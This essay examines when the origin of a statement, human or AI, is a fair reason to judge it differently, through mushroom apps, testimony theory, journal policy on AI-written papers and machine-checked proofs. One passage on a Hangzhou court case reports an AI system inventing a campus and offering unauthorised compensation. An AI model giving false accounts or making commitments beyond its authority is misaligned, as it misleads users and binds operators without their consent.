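# When it matters who produced a statement or work, and which of those reasons apply to AI outputs

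## When the origin of a statement is a fair reason to judge it differently

The provenance of a statement is the set of facts about who or what produced it, by what process, and who checked it. People rely on provenance constantly. Juries weigh a witness's honesty, patients take a doctor's word over a neighbour's, and a court will enforce a promise from one person but not the same promise from another. Yet logic textbooks warn students against judging an idea by where it came from. The two practices look inconsistent, and knowing when each is right has become more pressing now that AI systems also produce advice, arguments, reports and letters. The question applies to any output, meaning any text, image, sound or decision that a person or an AI system produces.

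The origin of a statement can affect how far a listener can rely on it and who will have to answer if it turns out to be false, even when the words and the facts are the same. Take the sentence "this mushroom is safe to eat". A botanist who says it has learned to tell one species from another. A stranger on a woodland path may know as much as the botanist or nothing at all, and the listener can't tell which. A market seller wants to make a sale, but a buyer who falls ill can go back to them. A chatbot has generated the sentence from a photograph and its training data.

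Public health advice already treats mushroom identifications differently depending on their source. France recorded nearly 500 poisonings from wild mushrooms in September 2026 alone, according to Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a page on the French government's information site. The page advises readers to take doubtful finds to a pharmacist or a mycology association, to refuse mushrooms sold illicitly by non-professionals, and never to eat a mushroom that only a recognition app has identified. French poison centres had traced some of the mix-ups to wrong identifications by such apps. In China, the television reporters 张 and 胡 (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, described a family of three in Guizhou province who were all poisoned after cooking wild mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled non-toxic. Experts told the reporters that such tools compare the photograph with labelled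 photographs, pick the most similar species, and then look up whether that species is poisonous. A snapshot often leaves out the details that separate a deadly amanita from an edible lookalike, such as the ring on the stem or the cup at its base. Anyone would want to know this before eating a mushroom, even though it is information about the source of the identification and not about that particular mushroom.

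### The genetic fallacy

Logicians call the mistake of judging a claim by its source the genetic fallacy ("genetic" as in genesis, not genes). Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* defines it as evaluating an idea on the basis of irrelevant history, while Scalambrino (2018), in *Genetic Fallacy*, defines it as drawing a conclusion "based solely on origin". The definitions lead to different conclusions when someone trusts a mushroom identification purely because a good botanist made it. This is not a fallacy under the first definition, because the botanist's training is relevant, but it may be one under the second, because the person relies only on the source. The first definition is more useful, because most people who ask a botanist have no other basis for judging the answer.

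Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces the consensus on the genetic fallacy to Hans Reichenbach's 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, which separated the context of discovery (how somebody came upon an idea) from the context of justification (what supports it). The usual example is August Kekulé, the chemist who claimed to have found the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring, so chemists had to test the hypothesis.

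In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement sets out the standard rationale for judging a statement without regard to its origin, before arguing that this rationale has limits. Whether a belief is true depends entirely on its content. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether a priest or a convict holds it and whether it came from eyesight or from a blow to the head. Likewise, an argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of the class, sex or motives of the person who puts it forward. Klement's example is a politician who backs a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose her seat otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong, and if she had taken it at the cost of campaign money, her courage would not make it right. Some textbooks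 use "genetic fallacy" only for attempts to discredit an idea by its origin, but the rationale applies equally to attempts to support an idea that way.

Several readers who disliked an essay by the literary scholar Martin Puchner attacked it by claiming that AI had written it. In *Words, words, words*, Puchner called this the "ad machinam fallacy", a relative of the ad hominem attack, and admitted to having committed it himself. He added that people may still reject AI slop.

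### When causal history bears on truth

Klement's argument is that the textbook rule is too broad. A belief's causes can be connected to the facts that the belief is about, and when they are, the causes are evidence. He gives the reasoning as a set of argument schemes, of which the most useful concerns reliable processes:

- A person believes some claim.
- The belief resulted from a certain process.
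- That process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.
- Therefore the claim is (probably) true.

Somebody with good eyesight who looks at a cat from two metres away in daylight is almost always right about where the cat is. If such a person looks and comes to believe that the cat is on the mat, we can infer by ordinary induction that it is. This is reasoning from the belief's origin. A stricter version of the argument starts from the premise that the cat's being on the mat helped to cause the belief. The conclusion then follows with certainty, but the argument is nearly circular, since nobody could establish the premise without already knowing where the cat was.

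The reliability scheme applies to an AI system's output in the same way as to a person's belief, provided that the process behind the output has a good record on questions of that kind. Whether the system believes anything makes no difference. Mushroom identification apps lack such a record. According to the medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, their accuracy is still too low for safe use in the field, and the false reassurance they create can delay a visit to a doctor.

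Reasoning from origin works much better in favour of a claim than against it. Klement's example of a worthless source is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Learning that somebody got a belief from the toy removes a reason to hold the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false, since the toy is right half of the time. To argue from origin to falsehood, one needs a process that is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such processes are rare. He imagines an arrangement of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it, so that the fact that makes the belief false also causes it. Identifying mushrooms by appearance can come close to this, because a deadly species that resembles an edible one will tend to be judged edible, and the tendency is strongest where the mistake is worst. For most mushrooms, though, a poor source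 leaves us knowing no more than before, which does not prove that the mushroom is poisonous but is still reason enough not to eat it.

Klement's more original contribution concerns the usual case, in which nobody knows exactly how a belief arose. People infer the cause of a belief as the best explanation of its existence, and that explanation may imply that the belief is true. Suppose someone in 2002 is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but cannot remember how she learned it. She knows that she does not pick up beliefs about the Olympics from toys or guesswork. The best explanation of her conviction is that she read it in a newspaper or heard it on the news, so it is probably right. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, abduction being the usual name for inference to the best explanation. It applies even in mathematics. A mathematician who has just finished a long proof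 of a surprising theorem may wonder whether it is correct, and may reassure herself by reflecting that she seldom accepts a bad proof, even though the proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it.

Inferences of this kind are easy to defeat, because a critic only has to offer a better explanation. In Klement's example, a man in a business suit walks into a convenience store, and an onlooker infers that he is going to buy something. If the man is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol, the inference fails, even though the original description is still true. The mathematician's reassurance weakens in the same way once she recalls that she finished the proof in a hurry and under pressure to publish. When someone defends a moral theory on the ground that our shared intuitions must be tracking moral truth, a critic may reply that upbringing explains the intuitions just as well. This reply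 is not a genetic fallacy, because the defender had already made the origin of the intuitions part of the case. It defeats only the argument from origin, so the moral theory may still be true.

The botanist's word about the mushroom works the same way. When a botanist calls it safe, the best explanation is that she looked closely and recognised it. If the listener finds out that she only glanced at it from a moving car, he loses a reason to believe her but learns nothing new about the mushroom.

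### Arguments and testimony

How much the source of a claim matters depends on whether the audience can inspect the grounds for it. An argument's premises and logic are open to inspection, whereas the audience accepts testimony on the speaker's word. Fallacy Files notes that a known liar's word deserves little credit, but that he can still construct a good argument, and his lying has no bearing on whether its conclusion follows. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), an essay on how AI systems ought to weigh sources, makes a similar distinction. In what Loi calls verification contexts, such as mathematical proofs or experiments with transparent methods, the source adds nothing that inspection cannot supply. In testimonial contexts, the speaker's expertise, incentives to deceive and expected position are all evidence, and ignoring them discards information. A seller who warns a customer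 off his own mushrooms is more believable than one who praises them, because the warning loses him a sale. On the assurance view of testimony, speakers also give a reason for belief by taking responsibility for the truth of what they say.

Most real statements mix argument and testimony. Suppose the botanist says, "It has no ring and no cup at the base, the deadly species around here have both, so it isn't one of them." Anyone can check that the conclusion follows, and the listener can look for the ring and the cup. But the claim about the local deadly species is still testimony, so the botanist's training matters just as much for that claim. Fallacy Files makes the general point that the origin of an argument's premises can be relevant, but the origin of its reasoning cannot. The source of an AI-written argument is therefore irrelevant to its logic, but it still matters for any factual premise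 that the reader cannot or does not check.

Inspection also depends on the inspector. A proof that a specialist can verify in an afternoon is testimony to nearly everybody else.

### Four kinds of reason

So far the source has mattered only as a sign of truth, but there are other grounds for caring about it.

A reason to care about who produced an output is evidential if knowing the producer helps us judge how likely the output is to be true or good. For example, "It will rain this afternoon" deserves more weight when a meteorologist says it than when a child does.

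An accountability reason concerns who must answer for the output and whether anyone was at fault. If a friend and a garage mechanic both look at a car and say the brakes are fine, they may be equally likely to be right. But if the brakes fail, the driver has a complaint against the mechanic that he does not have against the friend.

An authority reason applies when an act takes effect only if someone entitled to perform it does so. For example, "You can take the car tonight" gives permission if the owner says it, but not if a neighbour does, even one who knows the owner would agree.

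An expressive reason applies when people value a work partly for its producer's own feeling, effort or skill, as with a eulogy. In a comment on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Patrick Lin observed that readers can feel disrespected by people who write with AI, most clearly in personal messages such as emails and eulogies. The complaint would stand even if the eulogy were accurate and well written.

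A case before the Hangzhou Internet Court in China involved two of these reasons, authority and accountability. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and the system described a campus that did not exist. When Liang produced proof, the system offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. An offer from an authorised employee might well have bound the company, but the court held that the AI has no civil legal status and so cannot make binding declarations of its own, and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. On accountability for the false information, the court separately considered whether the developer had been at fault and whether Liang had suffered any harm, and found no liability. Neither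 ruling depended on how often the system gets its facts right.

### Holding the words fixed

These examples all use the same test. We keep the exact wording fixed, change the source, and see whether the right response changes. If it does, we identify which feature of the source makes the difference and ask whether an AI output has that feature.

People tend to skip naming the feature of a source that justifies judging its statements differently. "An AI produced it" does not name such a feature, and neither does "a stranger said it." A stranger's word is weak because the listener does not know his record, and it is no longer weak if he turns out to be a mycologist. Likewise, an app's identification of a mushroom is weak because of the app's error rate on lookalikes and because nobody competent has checked the result. Both can change. A better system might lower the error rate, and a pharmacist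 might examine the mushroom, which could leave the app's verdict with nothing to add (the pharmacist's check would then "screen off" the app). Official French advice is to distrust identification by app alone, which leaves room for an app's identification that someone competent has checked. Other features do not change with accuracy, so a system that names every mushroom correctly still has no authority to lend somebody else's car. A person or company may, however, take an AI output as its own and become answerable for it, which is known as adoption, and the adopter then has the feature that the machine lacked.

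The test is somewhat idealised, since a botanist and a chatbot will seldom produce exactly the same words. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concedes this in the post that Daily Nous reprinted in part, but he holds that an expert's authorship would still matter even if the texts were identical.

Whether a text is worth reading is a different question from whether its argument is sound. Schwitzgebel does not want AI-written philosophy in his inbox or in the journals, but he grants that "A sound argument is a sound argument." He is judging whether a text is worth his attention. A reader with limited time has to decide what to read before knowing whether it is any good, and who wrote it is a clue. Puchner can therefore oppose dismissing arguments as machine-made and still decline to read slop, as long as he does not treat his decision not to read as a refutation.

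Whether the origin of a statement matters depends on what is being judged, such as its truth, whether it deserves attention, the credit or blame due to the speaker, or its legal effect. The truth of "this mushroom is safe to eat" depends on the mushroom. Credit depends on how the speaker reached the claim, so a botanist who recognised the species has earned some and a stranger who guessed correctly has not. Blame depends on what the speaker knew and how careful he was, so a seller who suspected the mushroom was poisonous should be judged differently from one whose supplier deceived him. Legal effect can depend on who has the authority to make the statement. If a town lets a stall trade only with an inspector's certificate, the sentence allows the stall to open when the inspector signs it, but not when the stallholder does.

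Matthew Braham, a commenter on the same article, asked whether, if an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, its proof would not be worth reading. The proof's validity doesn't depend on its source, and it would be strange to refuse to read it. But who deserves credit for the proof depends mostly on who or what produced it.

Loi treats an argument's authenticity, credibility and strength as separate questions, but they are easy to confuse, and AI systems confuse them too. Loi ran the same-content test on several of these systems, collecting 2,976 ratings of six short policy arguments under varying attributions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average strength of 0.359 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights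 argument, the two names made almost no difference (0.742 and 0.721). A fixed preference for one organisation would have produced the same gap on both texts. Some of the written assessments suggest that doubt about whether the group would really have made the argument affected the score for its strength. The study cannot show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the College Republicans' name raised it, because it did not test the text without an attribution.

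## Authorship as evidence of quality

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that philosophy journals should reject papers written by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. His reasons are evidential, and the argument, as Daily Nous reprinted it, runs roughly as follows:

- Readers have limited time, attention and expertise, so they need evidence about how good a text's arguments are, as well as the arguments themselves.
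- The fact that a human expert wrote a text is evidence of this kind, and stronger than the fact that an LLM generated it.
- An expert who approves an LLM's draft has not written it, and approval is weaker evidence than authorship.
- An increasingly large part of a journal's job is to supply such evidence, because a paper's appearance in a demanding journal marks it as worth taking seriously.
- Journals should therefore reject AI-written submissions.

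Schwitzgebel notes that readers with limited attention must choose what to read, and that outside their own specialism they must also decide how far to trust the details and when to look for independent sources. A commenter who posts as Meme gave a half-written paper to Anthropic's model Claude and found some of the resulting reasoning hard to follow. Meme would have assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and kept working at it, but did not have that confidence in Claude's text and so had no good reason to make the effort.

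The claim about expertise is easier to challenge. "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs", Schwitzgebel writes, and another commenter questioned both "differently" and "better". Schwitzgebel argues that an expert's choice of words responds to things the expert could not list. For instance, a philosopher might write "justified" instead of "reasonable" and so avoid an objection that she has not consciously recalled. This is a claim about current models, and a better model could make it false.

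The distinction between writing and approving rests on two observations. Readers easily accept a word that is only approximately right once it is on the page. Experts also don't know everything that guides their own phrasing, so they can't check whether a draft is missing it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that people who publish machine-written text with surprising content either haven't investigated the content, and so don't know enough to post it, or have investigated it, and so could write something better themselves. But a researcher who has done careful work and writes poorly in English may not be able to write something better. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) notes that better-funded researchers could already hire people to help write their papers, and that many researchers whose first language is not English had to. Those researchers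 also put their names to wording they had only approved, though the helper normally worked from the researchers' own draft or results. Schwitzgebel does not call for a ban on all use of LLMs in philosophical writing.

### Effort as a signal

A well-made text also used to show that someone had put effort into it. Economists call this costly signalling, following Michael Spence's 1973 work. Observers can learn about a person's ability from an action if able people find it easier than others do.

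Polish is weaker evidence of quality when it takes less effort to produce. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 1,000 texts are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones are polished. That makes 180 polished good texts and 160 polished bad ones, so a polished text has a 180/340, or 53%, chance of being good. If AI raises the share of bad texts that are polished to 80%, there are 640 polished bad texts, and the chance falls to 180/820, or 22%. That is barely above the 20% chance for a text the reader knows nothing about. People who write without AI are also affected, because readers cannot tell their polished texts from the others.

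Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found a change of this kind on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. An LLM scored proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each one engaged with the particular job. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

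Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $25.67 cut in price, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring of 2024, the equivalent cut was $14.85. Employers had cared about proposals because, in the earlier period, workers who spent longer on them wrote better-tailored ones, and among those hired, better proposals predicted a five-star rating. In the later period, the proposal's score no longer predicted the rating. The later sample of hires is much smaller (1,659 against 8,185), but the estimate is so close to zero that sample size does not explain the drop. Time spent on the application still predicted good ratings, but employers could no longer judge it from the text. Among proposals that workers produced with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored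 lower.

To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the written signal from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The actual effect may be smaller, because real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the AI tool on the same website. They too concluded that cover letters had become less informative, and weaker writers improved theirs the most, but they found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. The two results are compatible, since employers can fill as many jobs as before with different people.

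Making writing easier need not weaken the signal. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of the Empiricrafting podcast, the economist Bo Cowgill said of his own research that AI can also make skill easier to detect under some conditions. In the worked example, polish would have become more informative if AI had helped only the writers of good texts. The effect also depends on which parts of a text AI improves. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that LLMs improved cover letters but did not get applicants more interviews, because they mainly improved standardised passages, which had less influence on recruiters.

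Before ChatGPT, the freelancers spent about a minute and a half on an average proposal, so the findings do not apply directly to work that takes months. Still, Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, reports something similar in philosophy. A formal apparatus used to suggest that an author had thought hard about a problem, but he has rejected apparently AI-written papers that carefully set one up and then never used it.

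### How a check can replace the source

When the look of a text stops being informative, readers can fall back on its source, or they can check the text. A check screens off the source when, once its result is known, the source tells us nothing more about quality. If H is the hypothesis that the text is good, the condition is:

P(H | check, source) = P(H | check)

Once we know the result of the check, learning the source does not change the probability of H.

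Suppose that half of the texts from a respected expert are good, but only a fifth of those from an AI system are. A check passes 95% of good texts and 1% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 texts by the expert, 475 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so a text that passes has a 99% chance of being good. Out of 1,000 texts by the AI system, 190 good ones and 8 bad ones pass, so the chance is 96%. The check narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 3. The source would stop mattering entirely only if no bad text could pass, but for most purposes texts that pass can be treated the same whichever source they come from.

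A weaker check leaves much more of the gap in place. If it passes 80% of good texts and 30% of bad ones, a text that passes has a 73% chance of being good when the expert wrote it and a 40% chance when the AI system did.

The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well on both sources. If bad AI texts are unusually likely to look sound, so that 10% of them pass the stricter check instead of 1%, the probability that a passing AI text is good falls from 96% to 70%. A reviewer who is swayed by fluent prose would pass more bad AI texts in this way.

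### Peer review as a check

Much of the reply to Schwitzgebel concerns how well journals check quality. Dale Miller, a commenter on Daily Nous, agreed that competent human authorship is a useful sign when he comes across an unpublished paper online. But he argued that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's worth that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter, "Marketeer", added that AI use makes a colleague's decision to send a draft weaker evidence of quality, but does not weaken the evidence from publication.

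"Grumpy Logician" disagreed, saying that publication comes nowhere near making the author irrelevant to judging a paper's quality, because published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in some top journals, and the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than the referees. Miller granted that he would also rather read a philosopher he respects, but he saw no clear reason to prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI. That reply narrows the disagreement a good deal, because "Grumpy Logician" relies on a particular person's record, which an unknown human also lacks.

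Philosophy journals have no measured pass rates, so nobody knows whether their refereeing is closer to the strict check in the example or to the weak one. Refereeing may also be getting worse. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that LLMs had written 7–17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science manuscripts, and reports signs that philosophy referees are using LLMs too.

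Schwitzgebel's argument better supports filtering papers before review than rejecting them afterward. Referees are short of time, and before review a journal has no referee's verdict to rely on. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Easwaran wrote that of a dozen or so papers he suspected of being AI-written, only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. About half of the papers, he said, argued that AI cannot be a knower or give testimony. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers both as an editor and as a referee, had not yet come across a good one. These reports support a low starting estimate of the quality of AI-written papers, but they cover only papers that looked AI-written, and a good one might not have aroused suspicion.

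Eli Alshanetsky accepted Schwitzgebel's point about the value of an expert's words but objected to requiring human authorship for publication. Alshanetsky argued that nobody can publicly verify that a human wrote a paper, whereas anyone alleging plagiarism can point to the original text. Editors would have to rely on pledges and on their own sense of what sounds human. Authors would then need either an established reputation or a style that a particular group of reviewers recognises as human, which would make anonymous review impossible. Jessie Ewesmont replied that editors can give authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and reject papers in clear ones, and that a stated rule would deter some people from submitting.

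Pledges look like a weak form of verification. According to another commenter, a study by Y. He and Y. Bu found that only 76 of 75,000 papers from 2023 disclosed AI assistance. Detection software may be better than its reputation. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog, reports on Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. The company's chief executive said that a bounty scheme had turned up the first long text from before 2020 that the program wrongly flagged, a poem that repeats the same six words four thousand times. But a low rate of false alarms does not show how much AI writing goes unnoticed, particularly once an author has edited it, and a rule that catches only unedited AI text mostly catches careless authors. In Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026), one respondent asked how editors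 could determine where any text came from, and added that a machine had written part of the comment.

### The case for publishing AI-written philosophy

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if an AI system can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. By excellent they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful, and they leave open whether AI can write such a paper yet. Their main premise is that journals exist to disseminate excellent philosophy. To support it, they imagine Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal with a letter explaining what happened, and the reviewers accept it before reading the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most readers to agree that the journal should still publish the paper, and they would say the same if Bob had produced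 it by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

Bob's publications might mislead a hiring committee about his abilities, but Eva and colleagues regard that as the committee's problem. Editors do not reject an undergraduate's excellent paper on the grounds that it would transform her career, so they do not judge papers by their career effects. The expected benefits of publication are the same as for any good paper, though Eva and colleagues think AI may be especially useful for surveying very large literatures and for noticing when philosophers are talking past one another.

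The sleepwriting case conflicts with Schwitzgebel's argument less directly than it seems to. Bob's reviewers have already judged the paper, and the story stipulates that it is excellent, so its strange origin is no further evidence of its quality. Schwitzgebel is concerned with readers who don't yet know whether a paper is excellent. The same distinction applies to the scenario that opens *Publishing Robots*, in which a referee admires a submission and then learns that an AI generated it. Eva and colleagues say that the referee should not change the recommendation. They are right if the referee's check was the strict one from the worked example, since confidence in the paper should then drop only from 99% to 96%. With the weak check, it should drop from 73% to 40%, and a second look would be reasonable.

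Their proposal also takes into account that attention is limited. Under their Sponsorship Model, at least one human must read an AI-generated paper, check its citations and vouch for its quality before submitting it openly as an AI paper. Journals would also cap the number of these submissions, for example by letting each philosopher sponsor one a year. The sponsor would do some of the sorting that Schwitzgebel wants expert authorship to do.

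People also disagree about what journals are for. Inframethodology (2026), a blog about academic writing, argues that publication does more than circulate ideas, since good ones find an audience anyway through working papers, seminars and emails. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) similarly treats academic texts as a means to something else. Daniel Groll, commenting on Daily Nous, contrasted philosophy with a cure for cancer, which helps patients who do not know how it works. He said a philosophy paper benefits only people who can appreciate it, and worried that philosophers would lose that ability if they stopped writing philosophy themselves. These are reasons to want humans to keep writing, but they do not show that a given AI-written paper is bad.

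In August 2026, as an experiment, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article largely written by an AI, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein had submitted. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the journal decided later that month to bar further AI-authored content.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, checking a proof by computer is a far stronger test than refereeing. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) explains that the conjecture says, roughly, that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. The proof comes with a formal version for Lean, a program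 that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules.

The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs had apparently been understood by a human yet. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining how that work got around known impossibility results. Most referees who received such a paper from a stranger would probably have given up on it. The Lean version made these warning signs irrelevant to whether the theorem was true. Lean does not respond to the quality of the prose, so persuasive writing cannot help a bad argument pass. Once a proof has passed the check, knowing who produced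 it therefore adds almost no evidence about whether it is valid. When OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

Only some of the 372 results came with a Lean version. For the others, readers had to rely on human checking and the track record of the system that produced them.

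Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. The Unique Games Conjecture is that a certain problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast procedure can translate every problem in a large class called NP into it. Suppose somebody wrote the formal definition and forgot to require the procedure to be fast. The procedure could then solve the original problem and output a ready-made answer. The theorem would become almost trivial, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous, identifies this translation between human and computer-encoded concepts as the difficult part of formalisation. Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof, and a competent reader can judge them without knowing who wrote them.

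A valid proof may still not be worth reading. Easwaran reported talking with someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen contained apparently correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, yet the researcher considered only about ten papers worth reading. The Unique Games Conjecture clearly mattered because so many other results depended on it. For a less famous theorem, somebody still has to judge whether it matters and whether the proof teaches anything, and an author's record remains a useful clue to both.

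### When a discount goes out of date

Claims about what AI cannot do have quickly become outdated. In July 2026, in the discussion of Schwitzgebel's argument, the commenter Eric Steinhart wrote that AI systems did not seem to be producing many deep new insights in mathematics. Within days another commenter reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used an Anthropic model to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Kris Rhodes then argued that a computer's mere claim to have solved the Riemann hypothesis was not worth reading, though it might be in a few years. Four months later Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at dinner the night before had asked him whether such a proof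 was still several years away. Rhodes had also correctly predicted that a formal check would be available when the proof came.

These successes do not necessarily carry over to philosophy. Patrick Lin pointed out that philosophical questions usually have no clear, verifiable answer, so a reader of an AI-written paper may never find out whether the effort was worthwhile. Matthew Braham replied that philosophers do prove some things, for example that one position collapses into another it was meant to avoid. Readers can check such a proof themselves, whoever wrote it. Lin's caution applies better to the large part of philosophy where a paper's value depends on judgement and the available checks are weak.

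It is reasonable to discount AI-written text when nobody has checked it thoroughly and current systems have a poor record on that kind of task. Philosophy papers in mid-2026 seem to have met both conditions. The discount should lapse as newer systems build a better record, and it should shrink to almost nothing once a text has passed a demanding check. Discounting the text again after that would count the same evidence twice, since the 96% in the worked example already allows for the AI system's lower starting point.

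A strict rule can prevent anyone from learning that the discount is out of date. If editors reject every AI-written paper unread, they will never see whether the papers have improved. A capped scheme like the one Eva and colleagues propose would give editors a running record of how papers openly written by AI fare with referees, and each journal could decide how much of its referees' time to spend on them.

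## Testimony: what a speaker adds by vouching for a claim

Few claims can be checked as rigorously as a proof in Lean. People learn what their medicine does, or whether the last train has gone, from somebody else's word, usually without checking it. Philosophers call this testimony, a term they use whenever one person tells another something, in court or out of it. They have long disagreed about what entitles the hearer to believe it. On one view, a speaker offers a guarantee in addition to a good record of accuracy. If that view is right, a chatbot with an excellent record might still be unable to offer a guarantee.

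### Why hearers may believe what people tell them

Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, think a hearer needs independent evidence of the speaker's reliability. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the hearer must have positive reasons to trust the speaker that do not rest on testimony, and no outstanding reason to doubt the claim. When a friend says he has a puppy, the hearer remembers that the friend is usually right about such things and infers that he has one. Testimony then "reduces" to perception, memory and inference, and the friend's word is evidence in much the same way as a barometer reading.

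Reductionists disagree about what evidence of reliability a hearer needs. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is hard to collect without relying on testimony. To check Alice's word, a hearer may need Bill's, and to check Bill's, he may need Carly's. Testimony may also have no single level of reliability, since people are good witnesses about their own taste in music and much worse ones about politics. Local reductionists want evidence only that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows nothing of the stranger's record, and a three-year-old has had no time to check up on her parents. Most people would say that both are entitled to believe what they hear. Some reductionists reply that the traveller does have some evidence, because she can infer something from the setting about whether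 a stranger is likely to answer honestly.

Non-reductionists hold that hearers have a right to believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, based this right on human nature. He thought people tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when a speaker is untrustworthy. This view easily handles the cases of the traveller and the child. But it seems too permissive in a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. The notebook appears to be in English and says that hungry tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to believe or doubt this, and would be foolish to believe it.

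A chatbot's answer is more like the notebook than the stranger's directions. It is in fluent English, but the reader cannot work out its source's habits from a general knowledge of people. Reid based default trust on a fact about human beings, whereas an AI system's dispositions come from its training. Even a non-reductionist who follows Reid should therefore want some evidence of an AI system's record before relying on it, as reductionists already do.

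### The assurance argument

The assurance view starts from what the speaker does. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), holds that a speaker who tells somebody something assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what makes the utterance a reason to believe it. The argument that the reason is not ordinary evidence runs as follows:

- Evidence supports a conclusion whatever anyone intends. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop shows that somebody was there, even if that person would rather have left no print.
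- An assurance supports a claim only because the speaker means it to. Nobody can assure a person of something by accident.
- An assurance is therefore not evidence.
- People nevertheless gain a reason to believe something when a speaker tells them that it is so.
- That reason must come from the assurance itself, in which the speaker takes responsibility for the claim and invites the hearer to rely on it.

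Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, explores the idea of an invitation by looking at what can go wrong between speaker and hearer. Suppose a man plainly needs to know the time, a woman tells him that it is noon, and he treats this as no reason at all to believe it. She may feel slighted. She would have no such grievance if he had merely overheard her telling somebody else and ignored it. Nor would she if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he would be doubting the watch and not her. The person she told can also demand her reasons, and can complain that she misled him if she has none. A speaker who wants to avoid this burden can hint at the claim and leave the hearer to draw the conclusion.

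The argument's weakest step is from the speaker's intention to the conclusion that an assurance is not evidence. An assurance must be intentional, but once someone gives one, the fact that a careful person was willing to give it is evidence like the fingerprint, and anyone may reason from it.

In Lackey's best-known objection, a friend tells Tom that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn listens without either of them knowing. The friend has assured only Tom. Tom and Evelyn know the same things about the friend and are equally good at judging speakers. It is hard to see how Tom's belief could be better supported than Evelyn's, and if it is not, the assurance has added no support.

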